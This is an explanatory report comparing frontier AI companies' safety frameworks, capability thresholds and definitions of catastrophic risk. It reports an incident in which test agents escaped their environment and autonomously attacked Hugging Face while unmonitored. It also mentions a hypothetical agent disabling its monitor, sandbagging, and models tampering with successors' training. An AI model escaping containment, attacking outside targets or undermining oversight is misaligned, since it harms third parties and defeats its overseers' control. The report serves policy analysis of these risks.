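# Catastrophic misuse and loss-of-control risks behind capability thresholds for frontier AI

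## What frontier AI companies mean by catastrophic risk and by a capability threshold

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones. Since 2023, these companies and some others have published rules for handling the risk that such a model helps someone make a biological weapon or attack essential computer systems, or acts against the wishes of the people running it. Each company has its own title for its rules, but the general name is a frontier safety framework. A framework describes how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results.

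Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which the company has to add protection, delay the model or restrict who gets it. The company's remaining options depend on how far along the model is.

### From training to release

A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers set by training. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. It then goes through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the better attempts. Developers test the model during training and again near the end. Their own staff then start using it. Finally, the developers release it to the public, usually with a system card, the document in which a company reports its tests and safeguards.

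OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes three stages for a model: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. During research, the model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. During internal deployment, when staff use it for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, so it can do damage before it is released.

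OpenAI held models back at several of these points in the summer of 2026. Its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a security test, and early evidence suggested that a coming model named Astra might be exceptionally good at cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also delayed parts of Astra's release. Its release plan, *Path to Astra* (2026), limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first.

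A company that runs a model on its own computers can still tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw the model after release. It loses these options if it publishes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so its last effective control over such a model is the decision whether to release it.

### How much harm counts as catastrophic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI set the bar this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It handles lesser harms through other safety work.

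To be on the main list in OpenAI's framework, a risk must meet four criteria besides size. There must be a plausible causal route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. People must be unable to bring about the same outcome in the same way with existing tools, and the damage must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The last criterion excludes harms that build up slowly enough for a society to correct them.

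California law sets a much lower threshold of harm. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework covering "catastrophic risk". OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with this law and its European counterpart. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The statute itself counts serious injuries along with deaths. OpenAI therefore now uses two definitions, and it acknowledges that they may differ.

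The European Union uses the term "systemic risk" without attaching a number to it. Its AI Act refers to significant effects on the EU market, including foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, largely leaves the cut-offs to the signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes the Code's requirement that each company define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the model's present level.

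Some frontier AI frameworks borrow from definitions of catastrophe that governments already had. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, cites the UK's National Risk Register in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The register defines a catastrophic event as one that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The US emergency agency FEMA gives no figure and instead refers to "extraordinary levels of mass casualties, damage, or disruption". The Forum acknowledges that AI developers have no standard numerical definition either.

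The NotPetya cyberattack shows how much the choice matters. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released the malicious software through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world within hours and wiped computers at the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other firms. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. There are no confirmed deaths, so only the tests based on financial damage apply.

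| Definition | Harm to people | Economic harm | Would NotPetya qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No, by a wide margin |
| UK National Risk Register (Frontier Model Forum) | More than 1,000 deaths | Tens of billions of pounds | No, but not far off |
| SB 53, as applied by OpenAI | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | Yes, about ten times over |
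| EU systemic risk | No figure | No figure | A matter of judgement |

Suppose "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion. OpenAI's own bar is then 40 times California's for deaths and 200 times California's for money. NotPetya, often described as the costliest cyberattack in history, comes to a twentieth of the lower figure. (Its place in the California row assumes that lost business counts as a loss of property, which a court might dispute.)

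The gap matters less in practice than it appears to in the table, because the harm figure doesn't trigger anything by itself. OpenAI uses it to choose which kinds of ability to watch, then defines the thresholds by what a model can do. A model that could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets would reach OpenAI's lower cybersecurity threshold, regardless of how much any one attack would cost.

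### What a threshold is, and what crossing it triggers

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each type of capability it tracks. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" when it could open a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent.

A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give "novices" (anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The help must be meaningful compared with what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Inventing a new threat falls under the Critical threshold.

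That comparison measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A chatbot that recites a textbook gives little uplift to someone who owns the textbook. OpenAI fixes its baseline in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which keeps rival chatbots out of the comparison. Some developers prefer to assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, including today's other models. The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks to both approaches. A fixed baseline is consistent, but it can put a careful company at a disadvantage when its competitors are careless. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which each release seems to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

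When a model reaches the High biological threshold, OpenAI must protect its weights against theft to a stated standard, and it must have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. A Critical model needs safeguards during development. For biology, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Safeguards are measures that lower the chance of harm from a capable model. Some act on the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists filtering dangerous material out of the training data and making a model "unlearn" what it has learned from such material. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Other safeguards include monitoring accounts, limiting access and protecting the model's weights. Anthropic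 grouped such measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 measures, which are aimed mainly at chemical and biological misuse and at theft of the weights.

Crossing a capability threshold usually means that a model needs more protection before release, not that it is too dangerous to release. The Frontier Model Forum separates two decisions. A company first asks whether the model could enable extreme harm without safeguards. If so, it asks whether the model *with* its safeguards is acceptable to deploy or to train further. For example, OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so, and in the same announcement judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

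Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm rather than what a model can do. The frameworks are much vaguer about risk thresholds than about capability thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it quantifies the harm but not its probability. The Forum points out that nuclear engineers can estimate probabilities from long records of component failure, but AI developers have no such records. OpenAI instead relies on a procedure in which an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision.

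### How a company decides that a model has crossed

Developers check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold by running dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do, or help with, something that could lead to severe harm. The cheapest evaluations are sets of questions or computer exercises that are marked automatically. In more expensive ones, specialists probe the model, or researchers measure uplift directly by giving one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools, then comparing how they perform.

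These tests measure the threshold only indirectly, because no company will have a novice try to make a weapon. OpenAI is fairly open about this limitation. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. A low score can help rule out a crossing, but a high score doesn't prove one, so the company adds expert probing and outside tests before making what it calls a holistic judgement. It also treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better ways to draw that ability out.

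OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold only because it couldn't rule that out. Anthropic has taken the same precaution, as it explained when it revised its policy (Anthropic, 2026). This is sensible, but it makes company announcements harder to interpret. "We are treating this model as High" may mean that testers saw the dangerous capability, or only that they could no longer show that the model lacked it.

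### How the frameworks spread, and the versions in use

METR proposed the general idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. The policy was based on "if-then" commitments, under which stricter safeguards apply if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described much the same practice, which it called "responsible capability scaling", and recommended that companies be prepared to pause development or deployment if the promised measures weren't ready. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023, according to OpenAI (2025). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

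That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. All twelve frameworks included measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model, but only nine used capability thresholds (those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA did not), and only eight gave conditions under which the company would halt development. By then California and the EU had also begun to write parts of this practice into law.

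OpenAI's current thresholds come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. The company applied them to Astra in September 2026, a few weeks after announcing that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) introduced in May, applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to the company's legal duties but doesn't replace it. METR's survey lists version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, in which the thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels.

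Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it split its old commitments into measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do and a more demanding set it recommends for the whole industry. It also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the overall danger from its models and explains where its protections fall short of its recommendations for the industry.

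## The risk categories and how companies differ on them

Companies sort risks by topic, such as biology or hacking, but the risks fall more simply into misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against the will of those responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them.

### Who intends the harm

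The easiest way to tell misuse from loss of control is to ask whether a person intends the harm. A criminal who gets a model to write ransomware intends harm, so that is misuse. It is loss of control if an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools) disables the software that monitors it without anyone intending that.

Misuse and loss of control call for different precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei (2026) ties misuse to developers' safeguards and how they test them. He ties loss of control to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

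The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is a harder case. OpenAI was running a security test in which its agents were meant to attack computers. But the agents broke out of the test environment and, as Fortune (2026) reported, launched an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face.

The incident was misalignment rather than misuse. OpenAI's testers intended some hacking but did not intend this victim, and the agents used means that their developers did not intend. Whether it was also loss of control depends on how long control must be lost for the term to apply. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses the term only for cases where humans lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and "cannot feasibly regain" it. OpenAI regained control, so the incident was a near miss by Meta's definition. The company then suspended research runs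 in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet.

A looser definition would count the model's escape as a brief loss of control. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that no monitoring was running on the model. An agent is hard to stop if nobody is watching it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

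Whether an incident counts as misuse or loss of control depends on what people intended. If a tester had deliberately told the agents to attack Hugging Face, it would have been misuse. If a thief tells an agent to rob one firm and the agent also knocks out a hospital's network along the way, the incident is both misuse and loss of control, because the thief intended the robbery but nobody intended the damage to the hospital.

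An agent has the same ability whatever the intention behind its actions, so intention is of limited use in defining a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers misaligned systems, but its test is whether an AI could carry out sabotage if directed toward that goal, "either deliberately or inadvertently". OpenAI had to prepare Astra, which it says took no part in the Hugging Face attack, for both misuse and loss of control. While the release was delayed, OpenAI strengthened protections against cyber misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model itself. Protections against one danger don't necessarily help with the other. For example, closing a criminal's account doesn't stop an agent that is out of control inside the developer's own laboratory.

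### Six lists compared

The table below compares five companies' frameworks with the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic's framework is version 3.4, in force since July 2026. OpenAI's is the April 2025 version. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, from April. The *Risk Management Framework* of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is from August 2025. "Yes" means a document treats the risk as a separate category.

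| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under research | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, including mass fraud | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a route to loss of control | No | As a source of other risks |
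| Misalignment or loss of control | Yes | Under research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | No | Yes, as "exploratory" | No | No | Yes |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only risks that every company clearly covers. The oddest gap is probably Anthropic's on cyberattacks, which dates from version 3.0 of its policy. Anthropic had previously listed cyber operations only as a capability under "active assessment", not as a full category. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations, split biological and chemical weapons into novel and non-novel ones, and added "high-stakes sabotage". The same rewrite dropped the company's implied promise to pause.

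Anthropic gave no reason for the removals. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have come to think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. That would fit Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic risk", which covers the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the lower figures in California's statute only in separate compliance documents. An attack on the scale of NotPetya would fall far short of Anthropic's definition. Still, the omission looks harder to justify now that a rival has put a model in its own highest cybersecurity tier.

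Unlike the other categories, sabotage, which Anthropic now calls "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. It applies only to systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that people rely on heavily. Anthropic expects this to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence that they are safe. The same model could therefore fall into this category at one company but not at another that gives it less access.

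Companies also disagree about where automated AI research belongs among the risk categories. Google says it can worsen misuse, misalignment and wider social risks at the same time. Anthropic similarly reasons that faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly. Meta places it under loss of control, because new abilities might appear faster than a company can test for them.

OpenAI covers more risks than its column shows. Its main framework has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A second tier, "Research Categories", contains areas that OpenAI thinks could lead to severe harm but that don't yet meet its criteria, including sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming on tests) and undermining safeguards. Its legal-compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, instead covers the risks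 the EU Code specifies: cyber offense, all four kinds of weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI had decided that manipulation didn't belong in its own framework, so it assesses that risk because regulators ask it to.

### How a risk gets onto a list

Meta explains its choice of risk categories in the most detail. It starts with an outcome to prevent and identifies "threat scenarios", the ways it could happen. For each scenario, it lists the abilities a model would need. It then tests whether the model could "substantially contribute", before any safeguards are in place.

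Meta's tests for an outcome are nearly the same as OpenAI's: the outcome must be plausible, catastrophic, "net new" (not achievable in the same way without general-purpose AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable. The main difference is that OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "measurable" as a separate test, while Meta includes measurability in plausibility, which requires a causal path to the outcome and at least one scenario along that path that Meta can simulate.

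Under Meta's "net new" test, an outcome can count as new even if some attackers can already achieve it. Meta asks whether the outcome is possible today at that scale, for that kind of attacker and at that cost. For example, a state intelligence service may already be able to break into a well-run company. The break-in would still count as new if a model let a small gang do it, or let the same service do it for a fraction of the money.

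The plausibility test excludes the most risks, since it rules out disasters that people can imagine but can't trace a causal path to. It also favors dangers that are easy to simulate. A laboratory can build a mock corporate network and have a model attack it, but it has no comparable way to simulate a society losing its ability to govern itself.

Meta applies its tests unevenly. For weapons, it requires a complete path to the harm, but for loss of control it requires only a path to the failure of a control mechanism, such as the ability to monitor a model in operation, and assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow. Meta justifies this by saying that many of the eventual harms are not reasonably foreseeable. That is reasonable, but similar reasoning would justify including other risks that Meta leaves out.

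Meta's cybersecurity section also includes fraud, extortion and scams on a massive scale. These losses build up victim by victim, and banks or courts can sometimes reverse them, so they seem neither instantaneous nor irremediable. Meta may have included them because it runs Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where scammers find many victims, though it doesn't give that as a reason.

Google's method is close to Meta's. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause such harm. Version 3.1 of its framework also added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant but not severe harm. These exist for weapons and for misalignment, so Google now formally tracks both risks earlier.

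### Nuclear and radiological weapons

The case for leaving out nuclear weapons is that knowledge was never the main obstacle to building them. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design the laboratory considered credible.

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Making either takes an expensive industrial program that runs for years and is difficult to hide from inspectors and satellites, and states guard the existing stocks. A model can explain the physics to a terrorist group, but it can't supply a reactor or an enrichment plant. Access to materials is less of a barrier for biological weapons, because organisms reproduce and much of the equipment has ordinary uses.

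Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Suitable material exists in hospitals and industry, but the likely death toll is far lower than from a nuclear weapon. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a radiation source from an abandoned clinic, and people passed its contents around without knowing what they were. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and the authorities screened more than 100,000. A deliberate attack could be worse, and closing and cleaning part of a large city could cost billions of dollars. An attack could therefore meet California's financial test for catastrophe while killing few people. Again, though, the attacker's main problem is getting the material.

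This makes Google's inclusion of radiological and nuclear threats less significant than it appears in the table. Google sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and defines it by how much a model helps "low to medium resourced actors". These actors are the least able to obtain fissile material, so unless someone supplies it to them, a model will almost certainly reach the threshold through biology or chemistry first.

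The argument from materials is much weaker for governments. A state that already has a nuclear program could use AI to improve its designs, production or missiles. Anthropic's policy could cover this, since its category for automated research lists energy and weapons development among the fields where fast progress could threaten international security. But for now the company tests only for automated AI research, which it considers easier to assess. Existing tests in this area, from any source, provide little information about state programs.

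### Manipulation

Google is the only company in the table with a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches the threshold when it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm by doing so. Google calls the threshold exploratory and the research behind it nascent.

The first version of OpenAI's framework had a similar category, persuasion, whose Critical level described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm, and left the matter to its usage rules and its investigations of influence campaigns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this reasoning "entirely unpersuasive". Mowshowitz accepted that much of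 the answer to persuasion has to come from society, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. Mowshowitz also put the question to OpenAI's o3 model, and o3's response included a recommendation to bring persuasion back at least as a research category.

Persuasion doesn't have to work on almost anyone to matter. Suppose a popular chatbot covertly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, and one user in a hundred changed sides. With ten million users it would have converted 100,000 people, which could decide a close election. (Changes of opinion don't translate into votes that neatly, and a real campaign would meet opposing arguments.)

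Much of the disagreement over manipulation is about what counts as a catastrophe. An election stolen through AI persuasion wouldn't be one as OpenAI defines it. To cause thousands of deaths, the persuasion would have to lead to violence, a war or something like mass refusal of medical treatment. The EU's definition of systemic risk could cover a stolen election, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and includes harm to society as a whole.

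Google accepts that harm from manipulation would build slowly and that society can defend itself, and uses both points to argue against more expensive security for such models. Under OpenAI's criteria, that slowness is a reason to exclude the risk. An exploratory threshold seems about right for a risk this poorly understood, because it gives Google a reason to keep measuring models' ability to manipulate people without implying that anyone has shown a route to mass harm.

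Anthropic deals with the problem through rules for customers. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The update gathers the company's prohibitions on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial, into one section that took effect in November. Such rules let a company act against customers it catches, but they don't require it to hold back a model that has become unusually good at persuasion.

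### What the lists leave out

No company claims that its list of risks is complete. Meta acknowledges in a footnote that there may always be "unknown unknowns", and it holds workshops with experts to look for new dangers. Its top risk level also covers a model that would introduce novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity Meta can't adequately bound. Meta could therefore in principle hold back a model over a danger not on its list, but somebody would first have to notice the danger, and the tests mostly cover the listed ones. Google says it keeps looking for further risk areas, and the EU Code requires signatories to look beyond its four specified risks.

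Companies deliberately leave gradual harms out of these frameworks. Meta calls such harms serious but leaves them to its other safety work, because it wants a framework it can apply and use to make decisions based on evidence. Anthropic likewise describes its policy as "not designed to be comprehensive" and points to its usage rules and research on social effects. A reasonable argument for this is that delaying one model by a month would do little about a harm that builds over ten years across many products, and that a list of every social problem would give little guidance on whether to release a model.

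Meta's and OpenAI's criteria require harm to be either instantaneous or irremediable, so slowness alone shouldn't exclude a risk. A slow change that nobody can undo would qualify, as long as the company could trace and measure the path to it.

The concentration of power may be such a change. A company, government or small group that controlled far better AI than anyone else had could gain an advantage that elections, courts and competitors could no longer correct. None of the six lists has a separate category for this. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in November 2026, says that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". Competition makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it does less to stop an executive from misusing a model inside the company, and it could fail altogether if one developer's AI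 began improving itself much faster than the others'.

Anthropic comes closest to addressing this, in its recommendations for models that automate research. It names "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" as a danger and recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on use. It has not promised to meet that standard unilaterally. Google is less strict about insiders and considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for now for the misuse abilities on its list.

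## The argument for holding back a model according to its capability

Frontier safety frameworks depend on an argument that companies rarely set out in full. It has five premises:

1. Some capabilities would materially raise the chance of a catastrophe.
2. A developer can detect these capabilities before it releases a model widely.
3. A release is hard to undo.
4. Safeguards matched to a model's capability reduce the risk, at a cost that is worth paying only above some level of capability.
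5. One developer's restraint lowers the total risk, even if other developers carry on.

If all five are true, a developer should test each model before release. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer should hold it back until the matching safeguards are ready.

The argument depends on every one of its premises. If developers couldn't detect dangerous capabilities, they would have to treat all new models alike. If they could easily undo a release, they could withdraw a model at the first sign of trouble instead of holding it back. If safeguards had no drawbacks, developers would apply them to every model and wouldn't need a threshold. And if one developer's restraint made no difference, holding a model back would mainly change which company sold a dangerous model.

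This report assesses premise 1 separately for each risk, in the sections on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI research and loss of control. Later sections cover whether tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold (premise 2) and whether one company's restraint lowers the risk (premise 5). Premises 3 and 4 depend less on what current models can do than on how release works and what safeguards cost.

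### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky made the case for if-then commitments, the idea behind Anthropic's first framework, in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). He has since joined Anthropic. A developer that makes such a commitment promises to delay deployment or development if a model reaches a specified capability before the required safeguards are ready. Karnofsky calls that capability a "tripwire".

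Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a non-expert well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and by "substantial" he means something like more than 10%. A developer should deploy such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that couldn't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model, so in practice it would have to pause development when it saw the capability coming.

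One reason for a company to set a limit on risk in advance is that it will be a poor judge of the risk later. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent a lot of money on it and has customers waiting. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk is acceptable. Setting the limit beforehand makes this harder, though it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates of the risk.

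Another reason is that protections take time to build. A company that expects to reach a tripwire in two years can start hiring now. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that its security team and several others had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the ASL-3 standard in time. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a clear trigger saves companies from paying for protection against abilities that models don't yet have.

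If-then commitments also suit people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who thinks it is decades away can accept a commitment that they expect to require little more than some testing, and someone who expects it next year can accept the same commitment because they expect it to produce real protections soon. Karnofsky hoped that companies would try out the rules first and that governments would then turn the workable ones into law. He wrote that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep the risks low.

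The obvious weakness is that a company can rewrite a promise it made to itself, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause. Karnofsky also suggested that early commitments include an escape clause, which would release a company from its promise if a less careful developer were close to building more capable models. Such a clause is more honest than a promise nobody expects the company to keep, but it makes the commitment weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

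### How far a developer can undo a release

A developer's ability to undo a release depends mostly on whether it has given out the weights, because it can't monitor, restrict or withdraw a downloaded copy. An open release also makes the developer's own tests much less useful, because other people can change the model, and tests on the original are a poor guide to how an altered version will behave. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's large open-weight models for less than $200 of computing.

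GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, separates safeguards in the model from those in its deployment. This distinction helps explain why so little protection remains once a model is downloaded. Monitoring and access control are part of the service through which a company offers a model, so they don't come with a downloaded copy. Safety training is part of the model itself, but users can remove it. Filtering the training data is probably the hardest safeguard to reverse.

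Premise 3 is therefore true of open-weight models but only partly true of hosted ones. A company can switch off a hosted model in minutes, but it can't take back what the model has already produced, such as a list of software flaws. It also can't recover weights that a thief has copied, which is why Karnofsky's example covers storage as well as deployment.

Withdrawing a model also does little good if nobody notices the misuse in time. A cyberattack can spread around the world in hours, as NotPetya did. A weapons project might take months or years, which leaves more time to close the user's account, but it might also show no sign until the end. Releasing a model and watching for misuse works better for harms such as fraud, where early cases are visible and each one is fairly small.

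This suggests that open and hosted releases should have different thresholds, although it doesn't settle how far apart they should be. Open weights have considerable benefits. People can use the model privately on their own machines, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and audit it without asking permission. Karnofsky thinks some risks could justify tighter security for a hosted model without justifying the loss of these benefits. But a developer can't undo an open release, so it needs to be surer of its decision beforehand.

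Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, express the difference as a multiplier on expected harm. They set it at 1 for a hosted model open to the public. It falls below 1 if only vetted customers have access, and it can exceed 1 for open weights. This approach is sensible, but the multiplier's values are their own assumptions.

### When safeguards are worth their cost

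Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives a test for premise 4 that he calls a high bar. The expected damage that protections prevent should outweigh their downsides, including any delay or restriction of the model's useful applications.

Some risks fail the test because protecting against them is quick and cheap, so the developer should do it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible, without waiting for a threshold. Others fail because society would adapt. If criminals used a model for mass fraud, banks would improve their fraud detection, perhaps before the losses became catastrophic. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion.

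The test requires an estimate of expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues calculate by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that each attempt succeeds, and the harm done by each success. The numbers in the following example are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt a mass-casualty attack. Each has a 0.1% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 1,000 deaths a year. In practice there would be no deaths in most years and a disaster about once a century. Now suppose help from an AI model raises each group's chance of success to 0.25%. The expected toll rises to 2,500, so the model adds 1,500 expected deaths a year.

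| Situation | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Expected deaths per year | Deaths added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI help, no safeguards | 10 | 0.25% | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Safeguards remove 90% of the increase | 10 | 0.115% | 1,150 | 150 |
| No safeguards, but one attempt a decade | 0.1 | 0.25% | 25 | 15 |
| No safeguards, and AI doubles the attempts | 20 | 0.25% | 5,000 | 4,000 |

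Having few attackers reduces the added deaths more than good safeguards do. The last row matters because people may be more willing to try something that looks achievable. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates it "likely or probable" that AI-assisted planning will increase both the number of attempts at catastrophic terrorism and their success rate. It calls an increase in severity a "realistic possibility". These ratings come from the scale that British intelligence analysts use, and nobody has measured the underlying quantities.

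The benefits lost to safeguards also have to be estimated. Suppose the same model would save 2,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but the safeguards reduce that number by 100 because they refuse or slow down some legitimate researchers. The safeguards are worth having if they prevent more than 100 expected deaths a year.

With ten attempts a year, safeguards pass this test once the model raises each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to about 0.11%. With one attempt a decade, the model would have to raise it to about 1.2%. The increase needed to justify safeguards is a hundred times larger in the second case only because attempts are rarer.

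Withholding the model altogether is much harder to justify. It would lead to another 1,900 deaths a year, so it is better than a release with safeguards only if the 10% of the added risk that safeguards leave would cause more deaths than that. With ten attempts a year, this remaining risk passes 1,900 deaths a year once the model raises the chance of success to about 2%. With one attempt a decade, it never does, because it would be about 1,000 deaths a year even if every attempt succeeded.

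The example supports the logic of premise 4. On either assumption about attackers, the safeguards' benefits outweigh their drawbacks only above some level of capability. That level is hard to find because it depends on inputs that nobody has measured well.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that none of the three inputs to expected harm from biological attacks can be observed. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks, nobody has observed how often such an attack succeeds from start to finish, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can give estimates, but there is no record of past attacks to check them against.

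Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much either. In the example, the chance of no successful attack in ten years is about 90% without AI help and 78% with it, so seeing none in that time would barely help us tell a harmless model from one that had more than doubled the risk.

The inputs for cyberattacks are better, though still rough. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for worldwide damage from cybercrime, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 totaled only $16.6 billion.

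An attacker has to get through every stage of a plan, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose an attacker without AI has a 40% chance of getting through the planning stage. A model that made planning certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance by 2.5, the same increase as in the example. It couldn't raise the chance any further without helping at another stage, such as laboratory work. This limit is a good reason not to infer a large increase in risk from a model's factual knowledge, but the reason weakens as AI gets better at guiding or automating physical work.

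### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

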